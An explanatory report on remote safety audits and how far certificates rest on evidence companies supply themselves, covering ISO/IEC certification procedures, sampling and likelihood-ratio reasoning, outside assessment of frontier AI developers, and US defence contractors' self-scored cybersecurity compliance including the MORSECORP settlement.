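# Remote safety audits and the evidence companies supply about themselves

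## What is a remote audit, and whose evidence does it rest on?

In a remote audit, the auditor examines a company without visiting its premises, using documents, calls, screen sharing or video. Auditors have worked this way for years in food, medical devices, aerospace, banking and rail, according to *Remote Auditing Activities for Accredited Food Safety Certification* (2020) by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a worldwide association of the organisations that approve auditors. The audit usually results in a certificate, which people who have never seen the company then act on.

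Standards bodies treat audits as a form of "conformity assessment". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the field's common vocabulary, defines this as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person or an organisation. In an audit, someone gathers information about the object and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set before the audit began.

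### The parties to a certificate

Suppose a company sells payroll software to hospitals. One hospital won't share its staff's bank details without some proof that the company looks after data properly, so the company seeks certification to ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security.

Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, write and publish that standard, but they never examine the payroll company. A certification body audits the company against the standard and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks and approves the certification body. The payroll company is the audited company, and the hospital is a relying party, meaning anyone who acts on a certificate or audit report. An insurer or a regulator could also be a relying party. Many fields also have a scheme owner, which sets the rules for how the audits run. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary,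 a scheme owner can be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body.

Standards also apply to the organizations that do the checking. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists one for bodies that certify management systems and another for accreditation bodies. The chain ends with the accreditation bodies, which attest to their own compliance, though similar bodies may also assess them as peers. More important for the hospital, the accreditation body assesses how the certification body works but does not audit every client again. The hospital therefore depends on whatever the certification body saw of how the payroll company actually handles bank details.

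The company could have skipped the audit and declared that it meets the standard. A company's own formal statement that it meets a requirement is called self-attestation. Carnahan and Phelps say that such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where somebody can remove bad products from the market. Certification, by contrast, has to come from a third party. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the thing being assessed. Hiring an outsider is not enough. If a consultant performs the payroll company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control, the audit is still the company's own activity under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

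Government inspections usually happen under a law rather than at the company's request. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, inspects meat and poultry products for compliance with labelling and packaging rules. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists regulators who enforce product laws as second parties, alongside purchasers, on the ground that they represent users' interests. Governments often combine these forms of assessment. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent third-party tests of children's products and backs them with penalties, market surveillance and recalls.

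### The auditor's distance and the origin of the evidence

The word "remote" describes where the auditor is, though it is easily taken to describe the evidence as well. A remote auditor often takes the company's word for things that a visiting auditor would see for herself. But a remote auditor can have other evidence, and a visiting one may still rely on what the company tells her.

The IAF guidance reproduces a chart of audit methods from ISO 19011:2018, the international guidelines for auditing management systems. The chart sorts methods by whether the auditor is on site or remote, and whether she deals with the company's people or works alone. Document review appears in all four combinations. The IAF therefore tells certification bodies that auditors can review remotely anything they would have reviewed in the company's office, most obviously documents.

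An auditor who visits the payroll company may still rely on evidence the company supplies. Suppose she reads a list of user accounts that an employee exported that morning, questions the security manager and goes home. She has seen the building and might have noticed a password on a sticky note, but her conclusion about who can open the hospital's records rests on the exported list, which she could have read at her own desk. A remote auditor can gather her own evidence without meeting anyone from the company, for example by opening two customer accounts on the live service and trying to read one account's data from the other. A laboratory does much the same when it buys a kettle in a shop and tests it.

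Distance still matters because it limits what an auditor can come across by accident. In the ISO chart, remote auditors watch work "with remote guide", so someone at the company may well be holding the camera. The IAF concedes that some tests and inspections may be impossible to do remotely. These limits are reasons to ask what a remote auditor could not reach, but they do not establish where the evidence came from.

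Evidence is firm-supplied if the audited company produced it, selected it or controls access to it. It helps to ask about each of these separately.

Financial auditors have the most explicit rules on how the source of evidence affects its reliability. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and *AS 1105* is its standard for audit evidence. *AS 1105* generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company alone, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. Employees' answers rank low and are never enough on their own to support a conclusion that a control works. The standard doesn't bind bodies that certify information security, but the reasons behind its rules aren't specific to accounting.

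The company may have selected the evidence even if it didn't produce it. It may choose which outside documents to hand over or which samples are tested. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to keep checking them after certification, using samples from the supplier or the marketplace. A transmitter taken from a shop shelf and one sent by the manufacturer can go through the same test, but the manufacturer chose only the one it sent.

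Evidence that a company supplies varies in whether the auditor can check it elsewhere. If the payroll company claims to hold a certain sum at a bank, the auditor can write to the bank. If it claims that nobody opened the hospital's files in March, the only record may be a log on its own servers. A forwarded document falls between these cases, such as a security report that a hosting provider sent to the payroll company and the company passed on as a PDF. The PCAOB now has a rule for such documents. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must then test either whether the company altered it or whether the company's controls over it work. PCAOB (2025) applies the rule to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

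### Four ways the evidence can mislead

Most crudely, the evidence can be false. In June, someone at the payroll company might write up the access review that the company should have held in January, and date it January. Auditors are not well placed to catch this. The PCAOB does not expect even financial auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and it requires them to do more work only when something suggests a document may not be genuine.

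Selective evidence is harder to object to because each piece may be genuine. Suppose 200 people left the company last year, and it closed only 40 of their accounts on time. If the auditor asks for examples and the company sends 20 of those 40, she sees a perfect record. The PCAOB bars auditors from projecting results to a whole population when they picked the items for a particular reason, such as size or apparent risk. That limit should apply even more strongly when the company picks the items.

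Evidence can also be true, complete and about the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe, when the standard covers the cord but not the heating element. The pot passes and nobody has lied, but the buyer still doesn't know whether it is safe. Certificates for management systems have a scope, which certification bodies publish, and the hospital would do well to read it. If the payroll company's certificate covers only its head office and a subsidiary holds the bank details, the certificate isn't evidence that those details are secure.

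Finally, evidence goes out of date. The PCAOB warns that watching a procedure gives evidence only about the moment of watching, and that people may behave differently when they are watched. To keep evidence current, certification schemes repeat some of the checks at intervals, which is called surveillance. How often the checks need repeating depends on how fast the thing being audited changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI models, says that an accurate conclusion about a developer may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep altering the models and the software around them.

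### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

The hospital learns that the payroll company has passed. How much more confident should it be? The answer depends on a comparison between two probabilities, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio:

P(pass | compliant) / P(pass | non-compliant)

The ratio is the chance that a company passes if it complies, divided by the chance that it passes if it does not. The hospital multiplies the odds of compliance before the audit by this ratio to get the odds after a pass. If the ratio is 1, compliant and non-compliant companies pass equally often, so the certificate provides no evidence of compliance.

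Suppose 1,000 companies seek the certificate, 800 of them comply, and 95% of those 800 pass, which gives 760 deserved certificates. Before the audit, the odds that a company complies are 4 to 1. We don't yet know how many of the 200 non-compliant companies also pass.

| Non-compliant companies that pass | Likelihood ratio | Total certificates | Certificates held by non-compliant companies | Chance that a certified company complies |
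|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 780 | 20 | about 97% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 860 | 100 | about 88% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 940 | 180 | about 81% |

In the bottom row, the hospital moves only from 80% to 81%. Compliant companies pass just as often in that row as in the top one, so a certification body can't give people a reason to trust its certificates just by advertising how smoothly compliant companies pass. It would have to show how often it fails noncompliant ones. That figure is hard to get because a certification body may never learn that it wrongly passed a company.

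A lenient audit can also fail more compliant companies than non-compliant ones. In the bottom row, 40 of the 60 companies that fail are compliant but had bad luck. The results also depend on how many applicants comply. If only half do, the three results become roughly 90%, 66% and 51%, which is much more alarming for a hospital that cannot tell which row it is in.

False and selective evidence lower the ratio by raising its denominator, because they let more non-compliant companies pass. An audit with a narrow scope may separate compliant from non-compliant companies very well and still have a ratio near 1 for the question the hospital cares about, which is whether its staff's bank details are safe. If the evidence is old, the ratio may have been excellent on the day of the audit, but the company has had time to change since then.

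A second certificate can make up for a weak first one if the two auditors make their mistakes independently. Suppose each auditor passes half of the non-compliant companies. Two independent passes then raise the hospital's confidence that a company complies from 80% to about 94%. But if the second auditor reads the same doctored log as the first, she will pass the same companies, and the hospital's confidence will stay at 88%, where it was after the first pass. Under a similar PCAOB rule, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

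### Why the question arises for AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models hold most of the evidence about how safe those models are, and much of it is confidential. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay private, partly because a published account of a safeguard can help people break it. But as a result, according to their survey of practice up to December 2025, most outside assessments use public information and products, and most evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user. With that access, they can rarely establish under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, adds that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks also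 depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, in which higher levels depend less on trusting the company's own statements.

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Working inside the company removes much of the distance of a remote audit, but it does not necessarily end the company's control over the evidence. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety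 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

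## How does a certification body audit a company without visiting it?

A certification body rarely does a whole audit remotely. More often, the auditor reads documents the company has uploaded, interviews some of its staff by video, and visits for the rest. The payroll company's path from applying for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to renewing it three years later shows who chooses the evidence at each step.

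The procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. A management system is the set of policies, processes and responsibilities a company uses to pursue an aim such as keeping data secure. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the clauses of this standard and of ISO/IEC 42006, a newer standard with extra rules for certifying AI management systems. Those rules don't apply to the payroll company's certificate, but they are specific on some points where the older standard is vague.

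### The application and its scope

The payroll company applies by stating the scope it wants, its sites and processes, the work it outsources, and whether a consultant has helped it. The certification body can decline the application. If it accepts, it sets the audit's objectives itself and sets the scope after discussing it with the company.

So the company proposes the scope of the audit and the certification body makes the final decision. The certification body's control is limited, though, because it learns which sites and processes exist largely from the application. If the payroll company doesn't mention the subsidiary that holds the bank details, the certification body needs some other reason to ask about it. ISO/IEC 42006 puts more of the burden on the certification body by requiring it to ensure that an AI company's scope covers all the significant processes and risks.

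The company also sets some of the criteria for its own audit, because under ISO/IEC 17021-1 the auditor checks it against its own documented processes as well as against the standard. If the payroll company's policy is to close a leaver's account within thirty days, she checks that accounts were closed within that time. She can object that thirty days is too long for the risks involved, but if she doesn't, a company with a lax policy may pass more easily than one with a strict policy that it sometimes breaks.

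### Agreeing to work remotely

The IAF's rules on remote work bind the certification bodies that its members accredit. The current version is IAF (2025), the third issue of MD 4, which has applied since 30 January 2026. A certification body and the company must agree to the use of information technology before it is used in an audit, and if they can't agree, the certification body must use other methods. The certification body must also document the risks to the audit, check that everyone has the necessary equipment, and state in the audit plan how it will use the technology and to what extent. The audit report must state how much the auditor used the technology and how well it worked.

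MD 4 sets no general limit on how much of an audit can be remote, but it lets other standards, laws and certification schemes impose limits, and accreditation bodies and certification bodies also set their own. UKAS (2021), guidance from the UK's national accreditation body, bases the usual remote share on how risky the client is. GUTcert's *Remote Audits* (2025), a German certification body's internal instruction, bases it on the standard being audited against. LRQA's *Remote Audit*, a certification body's note to clients from November 2021, lists several schemes whose owners restricted or prohibited remote auditing at that time.

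| Source of the limit | What it applies to | Remote share of audit time |
|---|---|---|
| UKAS | High-risk clients | Normally up to 25% |
| UKAS | Medium-risk clients | Normally up to 33% |
| UKAS | Low-risk clients | Normally up to 50% |
| GUTcert | ISO 9001 (quality) | Up to 50% without an individual risk assessment |
| GUTcert | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | Up to 50%, or 70% where physical assets matter little |
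| GUTcert | ISO 45001 (workplace safety) | Up to 35% |
| LRQA | AS 9100 (aerospace) | No more than 30% |
| LRQA | IATF 16949 (cars) and IRIS (rail) | None |

These limits allow exceptions. UKAS accepts higher shares if the certification body can justify them with evidence, and GUTcert accepts them after an individual risk assessment, though it regards a wholly remote audit as an absolute exception. When GUTcert issued its instruction, it still followed an older edition of the rules for certifying information security, and for those audits it also needed the German accreditation body's approval to go above 30%. RoyalCert, another certification body, gave itself until 31 March 2026 to move to a newer edition with new requirements for remote audits.

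None of the three documents derives its percentages from a measured error rate. GUTcert's are based on a department head's risk rating for each part of a standard. For example, reviewing a policy over video is rated low risk, and checking physical security or a production line is rated high. These ratings are sensible, but they are judgements about what an auditor needs to see in person, so the 50% figure does not show where remote audits start to go wrong.

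Two further documents offer guidance without adding requirements. ISO/IEC TS 17012, published in 2024, covers remote methods in audits of management systems and describes them as a tool that isn't intended to replace on-site methods. In May 2026 ISO incorporated this guidance into the fourth edition of ISO 19011, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). ISO 19011 concentrates on companies' internal audits and their audits of suppliers, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the requirements for certification. According to *Making Audits Fit for the Future* (2026), a summary by the certification body Quality Austria, whoever plans an audit under the new edition must choose the method deliberately, based on the risks, the audit's objectives, the complexity of the process and the technology available, and record the decision.

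The hospital may never learn any of this, because UKAS doesn't require the certificate to state whether the auditor visited. The details that MD 4 requires go into the audit report, which the certification body gives to the payroll company and otherwise keeps confidential. The hospital would have to ask the payroll company for the report to find out how much of the audit took place over video.

### What the company sends, and what it may black out

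Some remote audits consist of little more than an upload portal and a pre-audit guide, which explains what the auditor will ask for and how to prepare it. *Remote Audits for ISO Certification*, a guide for clients of the British firm Citation ISO Certification, describes one such audit. The client receives a link to a portal that lists the clauses under assessment, with examples of suitable evidence for each. It has 14 days to upload files for each clause, labelled and preferably dated within the last year. An auditor then reads the files and writes a report without holding a live session. Citation warns that not all the examples will apply, and tells clients that are unsure what to send to consult their own manual and decide what is most appropriate.

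In this kind of audit, the company chooses every file the auditor reads. If the files fall short of the standard, Citation gives the company a period to fill the gaps, and if the company sends nothing in time, it fails the audit. Citation uses the method only for annual checks on companies it has already certified that did well the year before, and never more than three times in a row. The payroll company couldn't use the method because Citation excludes ISO/IEC 27001. Citation says companies often find it easier to demonstrate their security controls through discussion and screen sharing.

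Citation nevertheless claims that the level of scrutiny is exactly the same as in an on-site or video audit. This is hard to accept, because an auditor on a call can ask to see the record next to the one on the screen, which isn't possible with a folder of uploads. Citation more or less concedes this when it explains why it excludes information security.

Other certification bodies want more live contact. LRQA asks the client to appoint a coordinator and to supply its procedures, project files and records, some of them in advance. It encourages the client to share its screen and expects senior managers to be available for "pre-planned" interviews. It also recommends supervising any access the auditor gets to the client's systems. The payroll company would still select many of the files under this arrangement, but the auditor could follow up on what she found in them.

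Companies may also hide parts of what they send. Citation tells clients to encrypt or redact anything confidential, in line with their own data protection rules. This is reasonable, since a list of closed accounts contains people's names. But if the payroll company redacts the names, the auditor can't match the closed accounts to the people who left, and the list proves only that the company closed some accounts.

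ISO/IEC 42006 handles the problem better. As NABCB reproduces it, the certification body must ask before the audit whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. It must then decide whether it can audit the company adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company arranges access. This reasoning isn't specific to AI, and a hospital would want the certification body to ask the payroll company the same question.

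### Preparing for the audit or for the work

Pre-audit guides have a legitimate purpose. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification bodies must give clients a detailed description of the audit process and the requirements, and a guide provides part of that description. A company shouldn't fail because a nervous employee couldn't find the right folder, or because it couldn't afford a consultant who knows what auditors like to see.

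Guides also save time, which matters more in a remote audit. In *Remote Audits* (2020), the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group, made up of experts under ISO and the IAF, expects remote audits to take longer to plan, at least at first, because both sides have to test the connection and find people who are free at fixed times. The group also tells auditors not to count time lost to network failures as audit time.

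A guide helps companies that do the work, but it also helps those that only want to look as if they do. Suppose the guide requires the payroll company to upload its latest quarterly review of who has access to what. A company that never holds these reviews can hold one this week, upload it, and hold no more until next year's link arrives. The file is genuine and looks the same as one from a company that holds a review every quarter.

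A guide undermines an audit much less if it names the requirement but not the records the auditor will sample. The certification body can safely tell the company in March that it will examine access reviews. If the auditor asks only during the call for all four of last year's reviews, and for the system's log of the accounts closed after each one, a company that skipped reviews can't make up for them in an afternoon.

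Even a small amount of coaching matters because it can lower the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of compliant companies divided by that of non-compliant ones. Suppose that without a guide 90% of compliant companies and 10% of non-compliant ones pass, which gives a ratio of 9. If a guide raises these figures to 99% and 20%, nine in ten of the compliant companies that used to fail now pass, which is fairer to them. But the ratio falls to about 5, because most compliant companies were already passing and their rate had little room to rise. Each certificate therefore gives the hospital less evidence of compliance.

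### Where explanation becomes consultancy

A certification body may clarify a requirement of the standard or explain a finding to the payroll company, but it may not help the company build its management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems and from providing internal audits to the clients they certify, because the auditor could otherwise end up judging her own work. If a certification body has carried out a company's internal audits, the remedy ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises is to wait at least two years before certifying the system.

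ISO/IEC 42006 is more specific about what certification bodies may do when they certify AI management systems. Under clause 5.2.2.3, in NABCB's text, a certification body may not give company-specific advice as a consultancy service or recommend specific solutions. It may not run a preliminary exercise that amounts to an audit, or use one to justify shortening the real audit. It also may not avoid the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. The preceding clause allows the body's staff to teach public courses using generic, publicly available information, and allows the body to do preliminary work solely to determine the scope of the audit and the client's readiness for it.

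If someone from the certification body tells the payroll company, "The standard requires you to review access rights," that is general information. "You have no record of a review since January" is the kind of finding a readiness assessment produces. "Have your HR manager approve a monthly export from this software" is consultancy, because the certification body would be designing the company's process.

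Certification bodies sell readiness assessments. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Pre-Certification Assessment* advertises a "structured, informal assessment" that highlights gaps and weaknesses before the formal audit, and calls the service "voluntary and advisory". The word "advisory" is in slight tension with clause 5.2.2.3, but it doesn't show that BSI breaks the rule. That depends on whether its assessors only name gaps or also tell the client how to fill them.

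In practice the difference can be small. An assessor who tells the payroll company that its access reviews leave out contractors has only reported a finding, but the remedy is obvious. The ban also lets independent consultants coach the company as thoroughly as they like, provided the company discloses in its application who helped. So the ban usefully stops auditors from assessing their own work, but it can't stop companies from preparing only for the audit.

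### Stage 1: reading the documents

In stage 1 the auditor reads the documents that describe the management system and judges whether the company is ready for the main audit. The company supplies these documents, but the standard requires many of them, so the auditor can notice if one of those is missing. She is less able to tell when a document describes something the company doesn't do.

After stage 1, the certification body tells the company about any areas of concern that could become nonconformities in stage 2. When it sets the interval between the stages, it considers how long the company needs to resolve them. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to tell the company what further types of records it may need for stage 2. So even a company that never saw a commercial guide knows a good deal about the questions before the main audit.

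Stage 1 suits remote work because most of it is reading. But the Auditing Practices Group warns that an auditor who doesn't visit may never deal with the main people involved, and may misjudge how well prepared the company is. The group thinks the company bears most of this risk, since it may lose its chance to fix problems early, while the auditor can use stage 2 to learn what they missed. That is less reassuring if the auditor also conducts most of stage 2 remotely.

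### Stage 2: talking to people and opening records

In stage 2 the auditor checks whether the payroll company does what its documents describe. She interviews staff, watches them work and examines records. The company knows the plan and the dates in advance, and can find out who the auditors are early enough to object to any of them.

Someone from the company normally accompanies each auditor as a guide. According to NABCB's text of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the guide may arrange interviews, provide information and witness the audit on the company's behalf, but the audit team must make sure that guides don't influence the result. Preventing that influence is harder over video. The Auditing Practices Group tells auditors to consider whether the images are live or recorded, and whether they show the whole site or selected views. It suggests comparing the images with floor plans or satellite images,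 and checking what people say in remote interviews against other evidence.

When a company's work happens on computers, its records matter more than a tour. An auditor can choose more of what she sees on a live screen than in a folder of uploads. For example, she can ask the payroll company's administrator to open the account system, sort it by date and click on the seventeenth entry, which gives the company a few seconds to react instead of 14 days. GUTcert rates this kind of inspection, including random samples picked inside the database, as low risk for a remote audit.

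Better still, the auditor might explore the records alone. The Auditing Practices Group thinks reviewing data without the company present allows a deeper and more independent look, but lists the risk that the company "loses perception of what is being audited and the sample". For the payroll company, that may be a loss of transparency. The hospital would count it as an advantage, because the company can't tidy up the sampled records if it doesn't know which ones they are.

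### Three hundred records from the company's list

The auditor can't read everything, so she takes a sample. Suppose the payroll company has 10,000 records of changes to people's access rights, and 1% of them are bad because nobody approved the change. If she picks a record at random, the chance that it is good is 0.99. The chance that 300 random records are all good is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 5%. The chance that she catches at least one bad record is therefore

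1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. With 100 records it would be 63%, and with 20 records only 18%. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching a fault needs a sample of about 3 divided by the fault rate. A fault in one record in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 records. (The formula treats each draw as independent, which is close enough when the list is much longer than the sample.)

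ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but doesn't specify how many records to sample. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample of the available information.

The 95% figure also depends on the auditor having drawn her sample from all 10,000 records, but she usually draws it from a list the company exported. If the list is missing some of the bad records, the figure is wrong, and she can't tell from the sample alone.

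| Bad records missing from the list | Bad records still on the list | Chance that 300 random records include a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 10,000 | about 95% |
| 50 | 50 of 9,950 | about 78% |
| 80 | 20 of 9,920 | about 45% |
| 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the auditor could read the entire list and still find nothing. This can happen without anyone cheating. Contractors' accounts may sit in a separate system, or the employee who exported the list may have left a filter on. Bad records may even be more likely than good ones to go missing, since if everyone forgot to export a system, they probably forgot to maintain it too.

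To test whether a list is complete, the auditor has to start from a separate source. The payroll company pays its own staff, so its bank statements show whom it has stopped paying. She can pick some of those people and check that each is on the list of leavers. She can also watch the administrator run the export without filters and compare the number of rows with the total in the system. The bank statements are better evidence, especially if the bank sends them to her directly.

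GUTcert shares this concern in its ratings for information security audits. It rates the risk of checking remotely whether a company's inventory of assets is complete as high, but as low for software and cloud systems that the auditor can access remotely. The low rating seems right if she can explore the system herself, but too generous if an employee chooses which screens to open.

### Findings and the decision to certify

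When the auditor finds that the company doesn't meet a requirement, she records a nonconformity, stating the requirement and the evidence. She discusses it with the company to make sure the evidence is accurate, but she may not suggest the cause or the solution. The company has to work those out and propose a correction.

Under NABCB's text, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it grants the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to review and accept the company's plan to correct it. So a newly certified company may still have minor nonconformities that it has promised to fix.

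Even for a major fault, the certification body can often verify the correction by reading documents that the company provides. If the auditor found that the payroll company had left former employees' accounts open, the company might send a new list showing that it has closed them all. Unless someone checks that list against the live system, the certification body is relying on evidence the company chose, as it did for much of the original audit.

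The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the audit. This offers some protection against an auditor who has grown too friendly with the client. The decision-makers can ask for clarification, but they work mostly from the auditor's report and recommendation and the company's responses, so they are unlikely to notice if the auditor sampled from an incomplete list.

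### Annual surveillance and renewal

The certification body must audit the payroll company again within 12 months of the decision, and at least once in each calendar year except the year of renewal. These surveillance audits needn't cover the whole management system, but each must cover internal audits, complaints, important changes and what the company did about earlier nonconformities.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes surveillance audits as on-site audits, but a note in the standard allows "on-site" to include remote access to electronic sites that hold relevant information. For a company that runs mostly on servers, this could cover a great deal. UKAS recommends that the first surveillance audit keep the same split between on-site and remote work as stage 2. Later surveillance audits can sometimes be fully remote, but the audit after a fully remote one must include a visit. Citation, which is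 accredited by a different body, ASCB, allows up to three upload-only audits in a row.

Between audits, the certification body depends heavily on what the company tells it. The company must promptly report any change that might affect its management system, such as a new owner or site. The certification body can also ask for documents or look at the company's website.

When something goes wrong, a certification body has better sources than the company itself. A hospital or a former employee can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether the management system is working. To investigate, it may audit the company at short notice or without notice. It must tell clients beforehand under what conditions it would do this, but it doesn't have to tell them when. In an unannounced audit, the company doesn't get the 14 days it would otherwise have to choose its files.

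Before the three years are up, the certification body carries out a recertification audit. It examines the whole management system, reviews the earlier surveillance reports and considers complaints. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, this audit must include on-site work, and UKAS expects part of it to take place in person. Citation recertifies companies either on site or by video call.

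## How often does a company's own statement of compliance survive an outside check?

Certification at least requires someone from outside to read the company's files, which usually doesn't happen with self-attestation. US defence contractors are a partial exception. Since 2020 they have had to give the government a score for how well they protect its data, and government assessors, consultants and a few unhappy employees have tested some of the claims behind those scores.

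### Scoring yourself out of 110

NIST SP 800-171 is a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) turns the list into a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5 for each unmet requirement that could let someone exploit the network or steal the data, 3 for each with a more confined effect, and 1 for each of the rest. Partly meeting a requirement generally earns no credit, though the method gives some for partial encryption and partial multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password).

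Suppose a small company that machines aircraft parts falls short on four requirements.

| Unmet requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Limit system access to authorised users | 5 |
| Limit access to sensitive data on storage media | 3 |
| Use multi-factor authentication (in place only for remote and privileged users) | 3 |
| Prevent the reuse of user identifiers for a set period | 1 |

Its score is 110 − 5 − 3 − 3 − 1 = 98. If it also has no plans for fixing these faults, it loses another 3 points and scores 95.

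A contractor can fail the first requirement and still score 98, which suggests only minor gaps. The department says that this failure makes all the other access controls ineffective, but the contractor still gets full credit for them. The department's database doesn't show the problem because contractors report only their total score, not their result on each requirement.

The lowest possible score is −203. A company starts with 110 points and loses 5 for each of 44 requirements it doesn't meet, 3 for each of another 14 and 1 for each of another 51, for a maximum loss of 313. The remaining requirement of the 110 is a written security plan, which has no point value because nobody can do the assessment without one.

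The department rates its confidence in a self-assessed score as "Low". Its confidence is "Medium" if its own staff have reviewed the security plan, and "High" if trained government assessors have also examined evidence and watched demonstrations. A contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give these assessors access to facilities, systems and staff. The department introduced a remote version of the "High" assessment during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it prefers a visit and acknowledges that a virtual assessment won't fully cover every requirement.

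### MORSECORP's 104

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. These dates come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and the company admitted them as part of the settlement.

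A score of 104 means that a company failed to meet at most six requirements. A score of −142 means that it lost 252 points. If the consultant used the department's method, MORSECORP had failed at least 56 of the 110 requirements, and that minimum assumes it mostly failed the requirements worth the most points. MORSECORP also admitted that until January 2021, the month it reported its score, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. The department's method doesn't allow a company to be scored without a plan.

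The consultant reported to MORSECORP, which controlled the score in the government's system and didn't change it for almost a year. Meanwhile, in January 2023, the company's head of security sued under the False Claims Act, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). The Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of the money recovered. The company settled for $4.6 million, of which he received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) dates the announcement to 26 March 2025. The settlement was the first under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

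### What assessors found at other contractors

MORSECORP is famous because its score was so wrong, so its case is weak evidence about the typical contractor. The best-known government figure comes from John Ellis, then director of the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, the Pentagon office that assesses contractors. In README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, he said that three-quarters of the 220 contractors his office had assessed over three years had failed to implement baseline controls. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, also quotes Ellis as saying that only 25% of assessed companies complied, but he was describing the same work, so this shouldn't count as a second measurement.

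These contractors were all contractually required to protect the data, so a 75% failure rate is bad. But it doesn't mean that 75% of self-scores were false, because a contractor could honestly report a score of 60, along with its plans for reaching 110, and then fail. To measure how often assessors confirm self-scores, the department would have to publish each company's own score next to the assessors' score, and Ellis's figures don't include that comparison. The failure rate could also be higher than the industry's as a whole if his office concentrated on contractors it was already worried about.

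An earlier audit has similar limits. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, and assessed the security controls at nine of them. The sample wasn't statistical, so the results can't be generalised to the other 12,049. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, says the audit found that the contractors implemented the controls inconsistently.

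Many defense contractors have given themselves very poor scores, at least when answering a pollster. In an annual survey for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, the average self-score was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Scores reached a record high in the 2026 survey, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that only 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident in their score, down from 94% in 2024. Perhaps some companies raised their scores faster than they improved their security, or perhaps they learned enough about the requirements to doubt themselves. CyberSheath profits from either explanation, and the survey can't show which is correct.

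An executive can sign a false statement of compliance in good faith. The Cyber AB (2026), the accreditation body for the Pentagon's certification programme, had to meet the same 110 requirements and admits that its self-assessments lacked rigour. A paid mock assessment and then a government one were more thorough. The Cyber AB blames a conflict of interest, since security staff who find a fault must report it to bosses who may see it as the staff's failure. As an accreditation body, it has an interest in arguing that self-assessment doesn't work, but its explanation is plausible.

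### Moving to outside assessors, and back

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 because it couldn't rely on contractors' statements. The programme has three levels, according to GAO. At Level 1, companies with routine contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. At Level 2, companies with more sensitive information must meet 110 requirements. Some may assess themselves every three years, but those with defence-related information need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. At Level 3, government assessors check another 24 requirements. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

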